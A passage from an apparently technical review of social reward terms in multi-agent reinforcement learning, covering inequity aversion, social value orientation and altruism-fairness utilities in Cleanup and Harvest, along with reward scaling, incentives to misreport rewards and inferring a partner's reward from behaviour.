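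This changes the Prisoner's Dilemma differently from a mixed reward. Against a cooperator, an agent prefers to cooperate when b is above 0.4, the same threshold as for α. Against a defector, cooperating gives a reward of −5a and defecting gives 1, so the agent always defects. Mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium, but mutual defection remains one, as in the Stag Hunt.

Inequity aversion can rank a fair outcome first when no fixed weight on the other agent's reward does. In the previous section's altered Prisoner's Dilemma, where a lone defector earns 10, an agent with b above 0.7 values (3, 3) at 3, (10, 0) at less than 3, and (0, 10) at zero or below. Two such agents therefore both rank mutual cooperation highest.

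### One selfish player, or one punisher

Fehr and Schmidt also analyzed the public goods game, a group game in which each unit contributed returns k/N to its giver. Contributing nothing is a player's dominant strategy if k/N + b is below 1. With five players and k = 2, a player therefore contributes only if b is above 0.6.

Players above that threshold may still refuse to contribute, because they would earn less than the free-riders. Fehr and Schmidt prove that nobody contributes in equilibrium if more than (k/N)(N − 1)/2 players are below the threshold. In the five-player game this limit is 0.8, so one player below the threshold is enough to stop all contributions.

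The result changes if players can punish each other after seeing the contributions. Suppose taking 1 unit from another player costs the punisher c. Full contribution can then be an equilibrium even if only one player is averse to inequity and the rest are selfish. That player needs b of at least 1 − k/N, so that it is willing to contribute when the others do, and its aversion to being behind must satisfy

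c < a / ((N − 1)(1 + a)).

For the fining beam in Cleanup and Harvest, c is 1/50. With this c and five players, any value of a above about 0.09 meets the second condition. Equilibria with low contributions remain, so the punisher makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

Human players follow a similar pattern. In the experiments without punishment that Fehr and Schmidt survey, 73 per cent of people contributed nothing in the final round. In an experiment with punishment, roughly 80 per cent contributed everything.

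### Comparing running sums instead of single steps

The formula assumes that everyone's payoff arrives at once. In a Markov game, rewards arrive at different times, and comparing them step by step gives misleading results. Suppose one apple appears on each step, and two agents either take turns eating or one of them eats every apple. In both cases, one agent receives 1 and the other receives 0 on every step, so the gap is always 1, even though only taking turns is fair.

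Hughes and colleagues solved this by keeping a running sum of each agent's rewards, in which older rewards fade. If rᵢ(t) is agent i's game reward at step t, its running sum is

eᵢ(t) = γλeᵢ(t − 1) + rᵢ(t),

where γ is the discount factor and λ is a setting that controls how quickly old rewards fade. The agent then trains on

uᵢ(t) = rᵢ(t) − a/(N − 1) × Σ max(eⱼ(t) − eᵢ(t), 0) − b/(N − 1) × Σ max(eᵢ(t) − eⱼ(t), 0).

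The original paper misprints the indices in the last term. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) gives the term as written above.

If γλ = 0.95, for example, an apple loses half its weight in the running sum in about 14 steps. When the two agents take turns, the gap between their running sums settles at about 0.5. When one agent eats everything, the gap grows towards 20. The penalty for taking turns remains, but it is tiny compared with the penalty for lasting inequality.

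The running sum also changes the effect of the weights. When an agent that is ahead eats another apple, the apple adds a penalty of b on that step, 0.95b on the next and so on, totaling about 20b if the agent stays ahead. At b = 0.05 this total is 1, which cancels the whole reward for the apple. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with a = 5 and b = 0.05. When the sum fades slowly, even this value of b, which is small by the standards of the economic model, can produce a strong aversion to being ahead.

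### Cleaning in Cleanup and fining in Harvest

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents in both grid games and tested each kind of aversion separately. Agents without a social term did not reach good outcomes in either game.

In Cleanup, groups in which all five agents were averse to being ahead reached a large collective return, with two agents consistently cleaning large amounts of waste. Cooperation did not depend on fines, but it did require a large share of the group to have the aversion. Aversion to being behind did not have this effect. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) describes aversion to being ahead as one of the first ways researchers found to get agents to cooperate in Cleanup. It applies the idea to reputation, with a term that mainly penalises an agent for having a lower reputation than its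 peers.

The results were reversed in Harvest. Aversion to being ahead helped only slightly, even when all five agents had it, while aversion to being behind helped much more. One agent averse to being behind was enough to make the group's harvesting sustainable, because it fined the agents that took too much.

The formula shows why such an agent fires. Suppose it has a = 5 and b = 0, and its running sum is 10 below one rival's and level with those of the other three agents. The gap lowers its reward by 12.5 on every step. If it fines the rival, it loses 1 and falls 1 behind each of the other three, which subtracts a further 3.75. Its reward for that step is −4.75 instead of −12.5, so it gains immediately, although the group loses 51.

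This makes the method very wasteful. Hughes and colleagues report that the group lost huge amounts of reward to fines, so collective return improved much less than the number of apples eaten. In 2026, Mohamed and colleagues trained seven inequity-averse agents in Harvest, and the collective return ended at −1,935.

Three small two-player games made the two motives easier to tell apart. The players sat in different rooms and could affect each other only by pressing a button. Agents averse to being ahead pressed it to give apples to a poorer partner, even when the apples came from their own supply. Agents averse to being behind pressed a button that destroyed a richer partner's remaining apples, although they gained no apples by doing so.

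To test whether timing mattered, Hughes and colleagues delayed the social part of the reward, so that agents received the penalty some time after the inequality that caused it. With the delay, aversion to being ahead no longer helped in Cleanup, and aversion to being behind no longer helped in Harvest. Both terms therefore seem to help partly because the penalty normally comes early. As soon as an agent overeats, the gap between running sums grows, which gives rivals more reason to fine it long before the apples run out. A delayed penalty arrives when the agent may be doing something else.

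### Why each aversion suits one game

Hughes and colleagues explain the difference between the games with payoff curves, a simplified form of the comparison by number of cooperators that they had used to test the games. Over a period too short for defection to do its damage, they treat a cooperator's payoff as a constant c and a defector's as a larger constant d. If a share q of a large group cooperates, the average payoff is

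d − (d − c)q.

A defector is ahead of this average by (d − c)q, so aversion to being ahead lowers its payoff to

d − b(d − c)q.

A cooperator is never ahead and still gets c, so cooperating gives more reward once bq is above 1. The original economic model limits b to less than 1, which rules this out, but the running sum repeats the penalty over many steps. If the total effect equals that of b = 2, cooperating is the better choice when more than half the group cooperates, and cooperation collapses when less than half does. This kind of aversion can therefore maintain cooperation only if many agents are already cooperating.

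Aversion to being behind works through fines, which change the curves in the opposite way. A cooperator is behind the average by (d − c)(1 − q). Hughes and colleagues assume that both payoffs fall in proportion to this gap, by a factor a_C for cooperators and a larger factor a_D for defectors, who receive most of the fines:

cooperator: c − a_C(d − c)(1 − q)

defector: d − a_D(d − c)(1 − q)

Cooperating now gives a higher reward than defecting when (a_D − a_C)(1 − q) is above 1, which requires q to be small. If a_D − a_C is 2, agents do better by cooperating when fewer than half the group cooperates, and by defecting when more than half cooperates. The group therefore moves towards half cooperating, even if everyone starts by defecting.

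These curves fit the two games because of what agents learn first in each. In Cleanup, an agent that is ahead soon learns that cleaning reduces its lead, since cleaning grows apples for others to eat. Early learning can therefore produce several cooperators. In Harvest, agents first learn to eat as fast as they can, so there is little cooperation for aversion to being ahead to maintain. The signal from this aversion is also noisy, because the effect of leaving an apple uneaten depends on a layout that keeps changing. A fine in Harvest reaches an agent when and where it overeats. In Cleanup, a fine can drive an agent away from the apples but does not make cleaning more attractive.

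The argument for fines depends heavily on defectors receiving most of them. Hughes and colleagues suggest this could happen because agents that keep away from the punisher may harvest less, and because punishers may avoid firing at each other for fear of retaliation. The model doesn't derive either effect from the agents' rewards. One reviewer of the paper also questioned why payoffs should change linearly with the number of cooperators. The curves are better at explaining the pattern in these two games than at predicting results in other games.

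### Aiming for a ratio

Social value orientation (SVO) compares rewards by their ratio instead of their difference. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, express this ratio as an angle. If ē₋ᵢ is the average running sum of the other agents, the angle agent i observes is

θᵢ = arctan(ē₋ᵢ / eᵢ).

It is 0° when the agent gets everything, 45° when it gets as much as the others do on average, and 90° when it gets nothing. The designer gives the agent a target angle θ* and a weight w, and the agent trains on

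uᵢ = rᵢ − w|θ* − θᵢ|.

If an agent's running sum is 4 and the others average 2, the angle is about 27°. If the agent's target is 45°, it has taken more than it should and is penalized for the 18° difference. The penalty would be the same if the sums were 40 and 20, whereas under inequity aversion it would be ten times as large.

Mohamed and colleagues use the same name for a different formula. Their version adds

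w(cos φ × eᵢ + sin φ × ē₋ᵢ)

to the game reward, where the angle φ sets how much the others' rewards count relative to the agent's own. This term works like a mixed reward, in that it pays the agent more whenever the others earn more. The version by McKee and colleagues pays nothing extra once the ratio is right. If every agent earns 1 or every agent earns 10, the angle is 45° either way, and only the game reward makes the second outcome better.

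McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at a time to play Cleanup or HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest in which apples grow in separate patches. In some populations all agents had the same target angle, while in others the targets were spread around an average. The table gives average collective returns and an equality score, which runs from 0 (one agent gets everything) to 1 (all get the same).

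| Target angles | HarvestPatch return | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup return | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| all 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| all 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

A target of equal shares had almost no effect in Cleanup, probably because agents that all eat nothing already have equal shares. When every agent had a target of 90°, the group earned far more reward, but a few agents collected most of it. The others could meet their targets only if another agent took the apples.

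McKee and colleagues conclude that diverse populations learn better all-round policies. However, they trained no population in which every agent had a target of 75°, so the gain over the 90° group in Cleanup, to 1,939, could come from the lower average target as well as from the diversity. They did train both uniform and mixed populations at an average of 45°, and diversity made little difference to Cleanup returns there. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of targets went with a somewhat higher median return in HarvestPatch when the average target was high, but they found no significant effect of this kind in Cleanup.

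In two successful mixed populations, individual agents behaved as their targets would suggest. Those with higher targets cleaned more waste and more often left the last apple in a patch. They also tended to go and clean while apples were still in view, instead of waiting for the orchard to empty.

### When the comparison misleads

Inequity aversion and SVO both treat a difference in reward as a sign that someone is taking too much. Demir and colleagues tested both terms in a version of Harvest where agents received different rewards for the same work. Five agents received 0.5 per apple and five received 1.5, and a beam removed its target from play for 25 steps. Under inequity aversion, the low-reward agents fell so far behind that they stopped moving. Under SVO, they aimed their beams at the high-reward agents because this brought the rewards closer together.

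Demir and colleagues replaced each running sum with its position between the lowest and highest values the agent had reached so far in the episode. An agent at the top of its own range then counts as doing well, however little reward it gets per apple. This change, together with one to the weights and one to how agents learn about each other's rewards, removed the perverse behaviour of the agents that got less reward per apple.

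The rescaling also fixes a problem with negative rewards, which are common when agents fine each other. Without it, the arctangent is −45° both for a very selfish outcome, where the agent has 5 and the others average −5, and for a very generous one, where the agent has −5 and the others average 5.

A running sum can mislead even when all agents are rewarded alike, because it counts only past rewards. Mohamed and colleagues point out that an agent that has just cleaned the river appears badly off, although apples are about to grow for it, while an agent that has just eaten appears far ahead. Hughes and colleagues had already listed their reliance on outcomes instead of predictions as a limitation.

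### Combining altruism and fairness over future rewards

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, compare future rewards instead. They presented the work at the AAMAS conference on multi-agent systems in 2022 and posted it online in July 2026. For each step of an episode, let Gᵢ and Gⱼ be the discounted rewards that the agent and its partner go on to collect. The agent trains on

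Uᵢ = ((1 − α)Gᵢ^ρ + αGⱼ^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The weight α has the same role as in the mixed reward, and ρ, which is at most 1, controls the preference for equality. At ρ = 1 the formula equals the mixed reward and ignores inequality, and the preference for equality grows as ρ falls. Wei and colleagues describe ρ = 0 as the setting that ignores inequality, which contradicts their formula.

With α = 0.5, the following three ways of dividing a total of 10 have these values:

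| Future returns | Value at ρ = 1 | Value at ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 9 and 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 10 and 0 | 5 | 2.5 |

At ρ = 0.5, an agent in the altered Prisoner's Dilemma would value mutual cooperation at 3 and either unequal outcome at 2.5. This utility therefore ranks the fair outcome first, as strong inequity aversion does. But inequity aversion can give an agent a reason to reduce its partner's return, and this utility never does, because a higher Gⱼ cannot lower Uᵢ.

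Fractional powers do not work for negative numbers, so Wei and colleagues apply the formula separately to gains and losses and subtract the second result from the first. For losses, this reverses the preference for equality. At ρ = 0.5, a loss of 5 for each agent scores −5, but a loss of 10 for one agent and none for the other scores only −2.5. The flaw probably mattered little in their experiments because the agents soon learned not to fine each other.

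Wei and colleagues tested pairs of agents in a harder version of Cleanup, in which half of all cleaning attempts failed. They ran each method ten times and counted an agent as a cleaner if it used the cleaning beam at least 50 times per episode on average. The reward column gives the pair's total per step.

| Method | Runs in which both cleaned | Reward per step | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| altruism and fairness | 9 of 10 | 0.31 | 0.77 |
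| inequity aversion | 2 of 10 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| fully shared reward | 0 of 10 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| own reward only | 0 of 10 | 0.12 | 0.34 |

With normal cleaning, both agents cleaned in six runs under the new utility and in three under inequity aversion. Agents trained on the fully shared reward cleaned almost as much in total as those with the new utility, but one agent did all of it, so the pair got less reward for each use of the beam.

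In Harvest, agents trained with the new utility earned 0.72 per step, compared with 0.58 for agents trained with the shared reward, 0.49 for selfish agents and 0.43 for inequity-averse agents. Wei and colleagues ran every method with the same single random seed, so this comparison is much weaker evidence than the ten runs in Cleanup.

Putting more weight on the partner's reward led to more cleaning in Cleanup and less overeating in Harvest, but an extreme weight made the division of rewards and work in Cleanup very unequal. Lowering ρ spread rewards and work more evenly in Cleanup but had little effect on the total amount of cleaning. In a five-agent version of Harvest, varying ρ between 1 and −1 made no significant difference, and only an extreme value of −10 helped somewhat. The advantage in Harvest therefore seems to come mainly from altruism.

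The comparison with inequity aversion changes both the shape of the utility and the rewards that enter it, so it does not show how much using future rewards contributed. It also involved only two agents, while Hughes and colleagues designed and tested inequity aversion for groups of five. Wei and colleagues note that their agents tend not to punish free-riders. This avoids losing reward to fines, but it also gives up the punishment that let one inequity-averse agent restrain a whole group in Harvest.

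### The forms compared

| Form | What it rewards | What it penalises | Where it has worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed reward (α) | any gain to the other agent, at a fixed rate | nothing in the way rewards are divided | Stag Hunts; the Prisoner's Dilemma if both agents have enough weight |
| Aversion to being ahead (b) | nothing beyond the game reward | earning more than others | Cleanup, if most of the group has it |
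| Aversion to being behind (a) | nothing beyond the game reward | earning less than others | Harvest with fines, even if one agent has it, at a high cost |
| SVO with a target angle (θ*, w) | nothing beyond the game reward | any departure from the target ratio | HarvestPatch and Cleanup, with targets well above 45° |
| Altruism and fairness (α, ρ) | future gains to either agent | uneven future gains | two-player Cleanup; two-player Harvest, mainly through α |

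## What the agent must know about the other's reward

A frequent objection to social terms is that the designer must know the other agent's goals in advance. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, point out that rewarding an agent for helping others takes the others' goals as given, although people's goals may be hard to express, ambiguous or even contradictory. The objection combines three separate requirements:

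- A reading is a number that tells the agent, during training, how much reward the other has just received.
- A formula is a rule, written by the designer, for working out that reward from what happens in the game.
- A common scale fixes how many units of one agent's reward count as much as one unit of the other's.

### Readings, formulas and scales

The social terms described so far all use readings. The agent receives each other agent's reward as a number, and the learning procedure doesn't depend on what earned it. If the programmers of Cleanup secretly rewarded one agent for visiting the corners of the map, the other agents' social terms would work unchanged. An agent that gets readings therefore doesn't need to know the others' goals beforehand. In Mohamed and colleagues' set-up, it doesn't need the readings after training either, because each trained policy acts only on its own agent's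 observations.

When a designer can see what a partner does but not its rewards, the designer can estimate those rewards with a formula, such as counting each apple the partner eats as 1. Designers also need a formula when they train an agent with simulated stand-ins for its future partners, because someone has to program the stand-ins' rewards.

Most of the terms also need a common scale, and some need a common zero point as well.

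| Form | What it reads | Effect of tripling the other's rewards | Effect of adding a constant to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed reward | the other's reward | raises the effective weight on them | none, if all episodes are equally long |
| Inequity aversion | the running sum of every other agent | changes who seems to be ahead | changes who seems to be ahead |
| SVO with a target angle | the others' average running sum | turns equal shares from 45° into 72° | changes the angle |
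| Altruism and fairness, as ρ approaches 0 | the other's future return | none | can change the ranking of outcomes |

A simulator meets all three requirements, because the programmer has written every agent's reward function, the program computes all the rewards on each step, and an apple is worth 1 to whoever eats it. Outside a simulator, as Mohamed and colleagues note, people cannot see how rewarding an experience is for someone else, and rival car makers have no reason to tell one another what their vehicles optimise. Money sometimes provides a shared unit. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) propose contracts in which agents pass on part of their game rewards, and these contracts assume that a reward keeps its value when transferred. That is reasonable for cash, although the same sum can matter far more to one person than to another.

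### Tripling one agent's rewards

A selfish agent prefers the same behaviour whether the programmers count an apple as 1 or as 3. With a mixed reward, the choice of unit can change which behaviour the agent prefers. The table shows the mixed reward of an agent with α = 0.2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, first with the usual payoffs and then with its partner's payoffs recorded at three times their usual values.

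| Own choice | Other's choice | Usual numbers | Partner's numbers tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperate | cooperate | 3 | 4.2 |
| cooperate | defect | 1 | 3 |
| defect | cooperate | 4 | 4 |
| defect | defect | 1 | 1.4 |

With the usual numbers, the agent defects against a cooperator and is indifferent against a defector. With the tripled numbers, it cooperates in both cases, although neither agent's situation has changed. In general, multiplying the other's rewards by k has the same effect as replacing α with

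kα / (1 − α + kα).

Here that gives 0.43, just above the 0.4 at which cooperation becomes dominant.

If the partner also has α = 0.2 and trains on the same tripled numbers, its own reward dominates the mixture. Its effective weight on the first agent's reward falls to 0.08, so it always defects. In the original units, the first agent then gets 0 and the partner gets 5, even though both have the same nominal weight.

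Inequity aversion can also go wrong in the opposite direction. An agent with a = b = 0.6 normally cooperates with a cooperator, because mutual cooperation is worth 3 to it and defecting is worth only 5 − 0.6 × 5 = 2. If its partner's reward of 3 appears as 9, the agent seems to be 6 behind. Mutual cooperation is then worth 3 − 0.6 × 6 = −0.6 to it, so it defects.

With one form of social term, the scale of the other agent's reward doesn't affect how the agent ranks outcomes. As ρ approaches 0, the utility that Wei and colleagues use becomes the product Gᵢ^(1−α) × Gⱼ^α, so tripling Gⱼ multiplies the value of every outcome by the same factor. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recommends the equally weighted version, called Nash social welfare, partly because designers then need not tune the relative sizes of the rewards. But adding a constant to the other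 agent's reward can change the ranking. In the altered Prisoner's Dilemma, where a lone defector earns 10, an agent with equal weights prefers mutual cooperation (3 × 3) to defecting on a cooperator (10 × 0). If its partner's payoffs are all 2 higher, the products become 15 and 20, and the agent prefers to defect.

### Comparing one person's utility with another's

Philosophers and economists call the scale problem the interpersonal comparison of utility. The standard theory, due to von Neumann and Morgenstern, derives a person's utilities from their choices between gambles. These choices determine the utilities only up to a positive scale factor and an added constant, so they cannot show whether one person's gain is larger than another's.

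The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if individuals and society all have rational preferences about gambles, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then society must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem seems to support the mixed reward, but it does not determine the weights. Harsanyi thought people could compare utilities by imagining themselves in another person's position, with that person's tastes. Lionel Robbins had argued in the 1930s that such comparisons rest on value judgements that observation cannot check. Amartya Sen and John Weymark later objected that the utilities in the theorem represent choices between gambles and need not measure how well off anyone is.

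A designer can still decide by convention how to compare the agents' rewards. Kampik, Nieves and Lindgren (2019), in *Empathic Autonomous Agents*, argue that agents can resolve conflicts of interest only with a shared system of values, and they build one that converts consequences into utility by the same rule for everyone. In their example, two vehicles reach a bottleneck that only one can enter at a time. The slower vehicle needs 20 units of time to pass and the faster one 10, and each unit of waiting lowers a vehicle's utility by 0.01. The slower vehicle should wait, because it would lose 0.1 by waiting and the faster one would lose 0.2. If the slower vehicle were an ambulance whose waiting counted three times as much, it would lose 0.3, so the faster vehicle should wait instead.

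Another convention sets every agent's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1. Demir and colleagues rescale running sums in a similar way, and the convention would also undo the tripling in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But it makes the scale depend on outcomes that may never occur. If the partner had a remote chance of a payoff of 15, all its ordinary payoffs would count a third as much, and a weight of 0.2 would again have the effect of 0.08. The convention also gives an agent with mild preferences as much influence as one with urgent preferences.

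Studies of people usually compare payoffs rather than welfare. In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) had people choose between pairs of payoffs for themselves and a stranger. Most gave their own payoff about nine times as much weight as the stranger's. If we ignore their feelings about inequality, this corresponds to α = 0.1.

Garrido-Merchán points out that with only one agent, every way of combining utilities reduces to maximising that agent's own utility, so single-agent reinforcement learning avoids these questions. A designer who finds a good α by trial and error in a simulator also sets an exchange rate between the two agents' rewards, and the same α gives a different rate in any program that records rewards in other units.

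### Why a partner would exaggerate

An agent that can't observe its partner's reward could ask the partner to report it, but a self-interested partner can gain by exaggerating. Suppose the agent has α = 0.1 and its partner intends to defect. If the partner reports honestly, the agent defects too, because its combined reward is 1 for defecting and 0.5 for cooperating. If the partner multiplies its reports by more than 2.25, the agent cooperates, which raises the partner's game reward from 1 to 5 and lowers the agent's from 1 to 0.

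Requiring reports to run from 0 to 1 does not remove the incentive to misreport. On that scale, the partner's payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma are 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1. If the partner defects and reports honestly, the agent cooperates only if α is above 0.2. If the partner defects and reports mutual defection as 0 instead of 0.2, the agent cooperates at any α above 0.17.

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves a general result of this kind. In its model, several groups each report how much they value a language model's possible answers. A provider then trains one model to maximise the sum of the reported values, minus a penalty for moving far from the original model. Each group's values must add up to 1 or have a maximum of 1. Under mild conditions, a group that prefers some answers to others, but gives them all some value,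 can always gain by under-reporting the value of the answer it likes least, whatever the other groups report. For example, a group that values two answers at 0.6 and 0.4 can report 1 and 0, which makes its preference count five times as much.

Mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested people have reason to be honest, offers a remedy called the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment, in which each participant pays for the loss that its report causes the others. With a mixed reward, the partner should pay the agent's loss multiplied by (1 − α)/α, the rate at which the agent trades its own reward for its partner's. At α = 0.1, a partner that exaggerates to make the agent give up 1 unit must pay 9 but gains only 4, so it does better by being honest. Sun and colleagues adapt these payments to language models and prove that the payments make honesty the best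 strategy for every group, or approximately the best when the reports contain errors.

The remedy requires a currency that all participants value in the same way, so it again depends on a common scale. It also requires someone able to collect the payments. A designer can charge agents inside a simulator, but can charge another firm's machine only under an agreement with that firm. Methods that change the training rule have drawbacks too. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a way of training on human feedback that discourages strategic answers but reduces the quality of the final policy.

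### What a partner's behaviour leaves open

An agent can watch its partner instead of asking about its reward. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain the partner's behaviour. But many reward functions explain the same behaviour, and some of the differences between them matter greatly for a social term.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a partner that always defects shows that it prefers 5 to 3 and 1 to 0. But a prosocial agent needs to know that its own cooperation raises the partner's payoff from 1 to 5 if the partner defects, or from 0 to 3 if the partner cooperates. The partner's behavior doesn't reveal this, because the partner never gets to choose between those outcomes. If its payoffs were 10 higher whenever the agent defected, it would still gain 2 by defecting against a cooperator and 1 by defecting against a defector. It would therefore behave exactly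 as before, however rational or careless it was, even though the agent could now help it most by defecting.

Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find the same gap in the Stag Hunt. If both players hunt, an observer learns only that each finds hunting at least as good as foraging when its partner hunts. The other payoffs could be anything, including values that make hunting dominant. An observer can learn more when players make mistakes. In a numerical example with two players who err at different rates, the observer can work out that hunting is better than foraging by 3 when the partner hunts and worse by 1 when the partner forages. But this doesn't show how much a player gains from its partner's hunting, because rewards depend on what both players do, while each player's policy covers only its own actions.

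Under stronger assumptions, an observer can recover the reward from behaviour. Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, study two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features and that both players choose better actions more often, to a degree the observer knows. If the players have m and n actions, their behaviour gives m + n − 2 equations for the d weights. The weights are unique if and only if d of these equations are independent. Otherwise, the observer gets a set of possible rewards. The result helps outside observers more than it helps a designer of social terms, because a player who knows it is in such a game already knows that the other's reward is the negative of its own.

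### How rational is the partner?

To infer a reward, an observer has to assume something about how well the partner pursues it. A common choice is the Boltzmann model, in which the partner is more likely to choose better actions and a number called the temperature sets how random its choices are. If a partner picks one of two actions 88 per cent of the time, the inferred difference in value between them is 2 if the temperature is 1, and 6 if it is 3.

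*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) shows that behaviour alone cannot reveal the size of a player's rewards, because a careful player in a low-stakes game acts exactly like a careless one in a high-stakes game. The paper gets around this by assuming the overall size of the reward. If that assumption is wrong, the estimate still gets the relative importance of the reward's features right, but it is too large or too small by the same factor as the assumption. In a mixed reward, such an error can turn an agent that sometimes defects into one that always cooperates, as in the example with tripled numbers.

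The error matters much less when an observer only wants to know what one agent prefers. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) call rescaling a reward harmless because it doesn't change the order of preferences. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that under the Boltzmann model, a wrong temperature still gives the correct ranking of policies. Neither conclusion holds for a sum of two agents' rewards.

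Skalse and Abate also show that, even when the temperature is known, the partner's behaviour does not reveal whether its reward includes potential-based shaping. This ambiguity is harmless to a mixed reward, because α times a potential-based term is still potential-based. A partner that always acts optimally reveals less, because its behaviour shows which policies are best for it but usually not how the others rank. A prosocial agent often needs that ranking to choose between outcomes that are all worse than the partner's best.

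Skalse and Abate also prove that a reward inferred in one environment may be badly wrong in another that responds even slightly differently to the same actions. This matters because the agent is part of its partner's environment, which changes as the agent learns to help. Franzmeyer and colleagues point out that nobody can collect examples of the partner's best behaviour before the agent has learned to help, because that behaviour depends on the agent's help. They therefore avoid inferring rewards at all.

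An agent cannot rule out any reward function from its partner's behaviour if it assumes nothing about the partner's rationality. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that some way of planning would produce any given behaviour from any given reward. For example, a partner that skilfully pursues a reward acts exactly like one that has the opposite reward and always makes the worst choice by that reward. Preferring the simpler explanation does not help, because the two are about equally simple. An agent that settled on the wrong explanation would try to harm its partner, because its mixed reward would score harm as help. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the agent needs assumptions about rewards or rationality that no amount of observation can supply.

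### Separating interests from altruism

A partner's own reward is also harder to infer from its choices if the partner cares about others. Stanley and colleagues note that a person may choose the same division of payoffs out of generosity, guilt, indifference or a wish to come out ahead. An agent that mistakes a partner's generosity for self-interest will misjudge what the partner wants for itself.

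In *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025) show that an observer can separate an agent's intrinsic reward from its concern for others by watching the same agents in different groups. In their model, an agent's reward is its own intrinsic reward plus a weight times the average intrinsic reward of the others in its group. They prove that if an observer sees each agent in two groups that differ enough, the observer can recover every weight exactly and every intrinsic reward up to an additive constant. The proof assumes that the observer knows how random the agents' choices are, which fixes the scale of the rewards.

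The idea was tested in randomly generated games for three players drawn from a pool of four. The best method's error in estimating the weights was 0.024 with data from several groups and 0.352 with data from only one, on a scale where random guessing scores 1.

They then simulated a kitchen with three slightly spiteful chefs, two of whom worked each shift. After inferring the chefs' intrinsic rewards, they replaced one chef with an AI partner and varied its altruism. When they inferred the rewards from all three pairings of chefs, the remaining chef did almost as well as with a partner that knew the true rewards. When they used an earlier method that used data from only one pairing, making the AI partner more altruistic did not help the chef and sometimes left it worse off. The conditions favoured inference because the simulated chefs' choices followed the kind of noisy rationality that the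 best method looks for, and the kitchen had only 3,420 states.

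## Estimating a reward the agent cannot see

A designer who cannot observe a partner's reward can have the agent estimate it. The agent can calculate the reward it would receive in the partner's position, or fit a reward function to the partner's behaviour. It can also help the partner without estimating its reward, by keeping the partner's options open, which is useful for most goals. Each method uses an assumption in place of knowledge of the partner's goal, and fails when that assumption is false.

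### Swapping places with a cat

Q-learning trains an agent to estimate Q(x, a), the discounted return it can expect if it takes action a in state x and then acts as well as it can. A deep Q-network, or DQN, is a neural network that makes this estimate. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, added a second, empathic network, which the agent uses to choose its actions. Each training step works as follows:

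1. The agent acts, receives its own reward r and reaches a new state x′.
2. It moves the ordinary network's estimate towards y = r + γ max Q(x′, a′), where the maximum is over its next actions a′.
3. It constructs an imagined state x″ in which it and the other agent have changed places.
4. It moves the empathic network's estimate towards (1 − α)y + αγ max Q(x″, a′).

The second part of the last formula uses the return the learner would expect from the other agent's position in place of that agent's reward. Both parts use the ordinary network, so the agent considers how its next move affects the other agent but plans as if it would act selfishly afterwards.

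In one test, a robot shares a room with a cat that wanders at random. The robot earns 1 for every step it stays in operation, up to 500 steps. When the two collide, whichever is above or to the right harms the other. Harm to the robot ends the episode, while a harmed cat leaves the room. The cat is the only danger in the room, so a selfish robot gains by harming it. As Bussmann and colleagues lowered the weight on the robot's own reward, the robot harmed the cat less often. It also learned more slowly, but it eventually found ways to survive without harming the cat. The robot had learned from its own collisions which positions are dangerous, and the swap let it apply that knowledge to the cat.

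In another test, the robot and a randomly moving human collected nine batteries. Each one's first battery was worth 1, the second 0.9, and so on. A robot with five batteries would therefore gain 0.5 from the next one, while a human with none would gain 1. Their rewards were most equal at α = 0.5, and at α = 0.75 the robot took fewer batteries than the human.

The method works even though the cat and the human move at random, so an observer could not infer their rewards from their behaviour. It instead assumes that the other agent would get the same reward as the learner in the same position. This is reasonable for physical harm but not for many other rewards. For example, Bussmann and colleagues note that a robot may be rewarded for plugging itself into a wall, which would not benefit a cat. They suggest projecting only negative rewards, or letting the other agent signal when it has been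 hurt. They wrote the swap by hand, and it used the cat's position even when the cat was outside the robot's view.

### A model of one's own reward

Mohamed and colleagues applied the same idea to groups of agents that all learn at the same time. During training, each agent receives every agent's observations and actions but only its own reward. Each observation is centred on the agent that makes it, so an agent can evaluate another's observation as if it were its own, without constructing a swapped state.

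Agent i fits a model fᵢ to its own experience, minimising the squared error between fᵢ(o, a, o′) and the reward it received. Here o and o′ are its observations before and after action a. It then applies the model to what happened to agent j:

r̂ᵢⱼ = fᵢ(oⱼ, aⱼ, oⱼ′).

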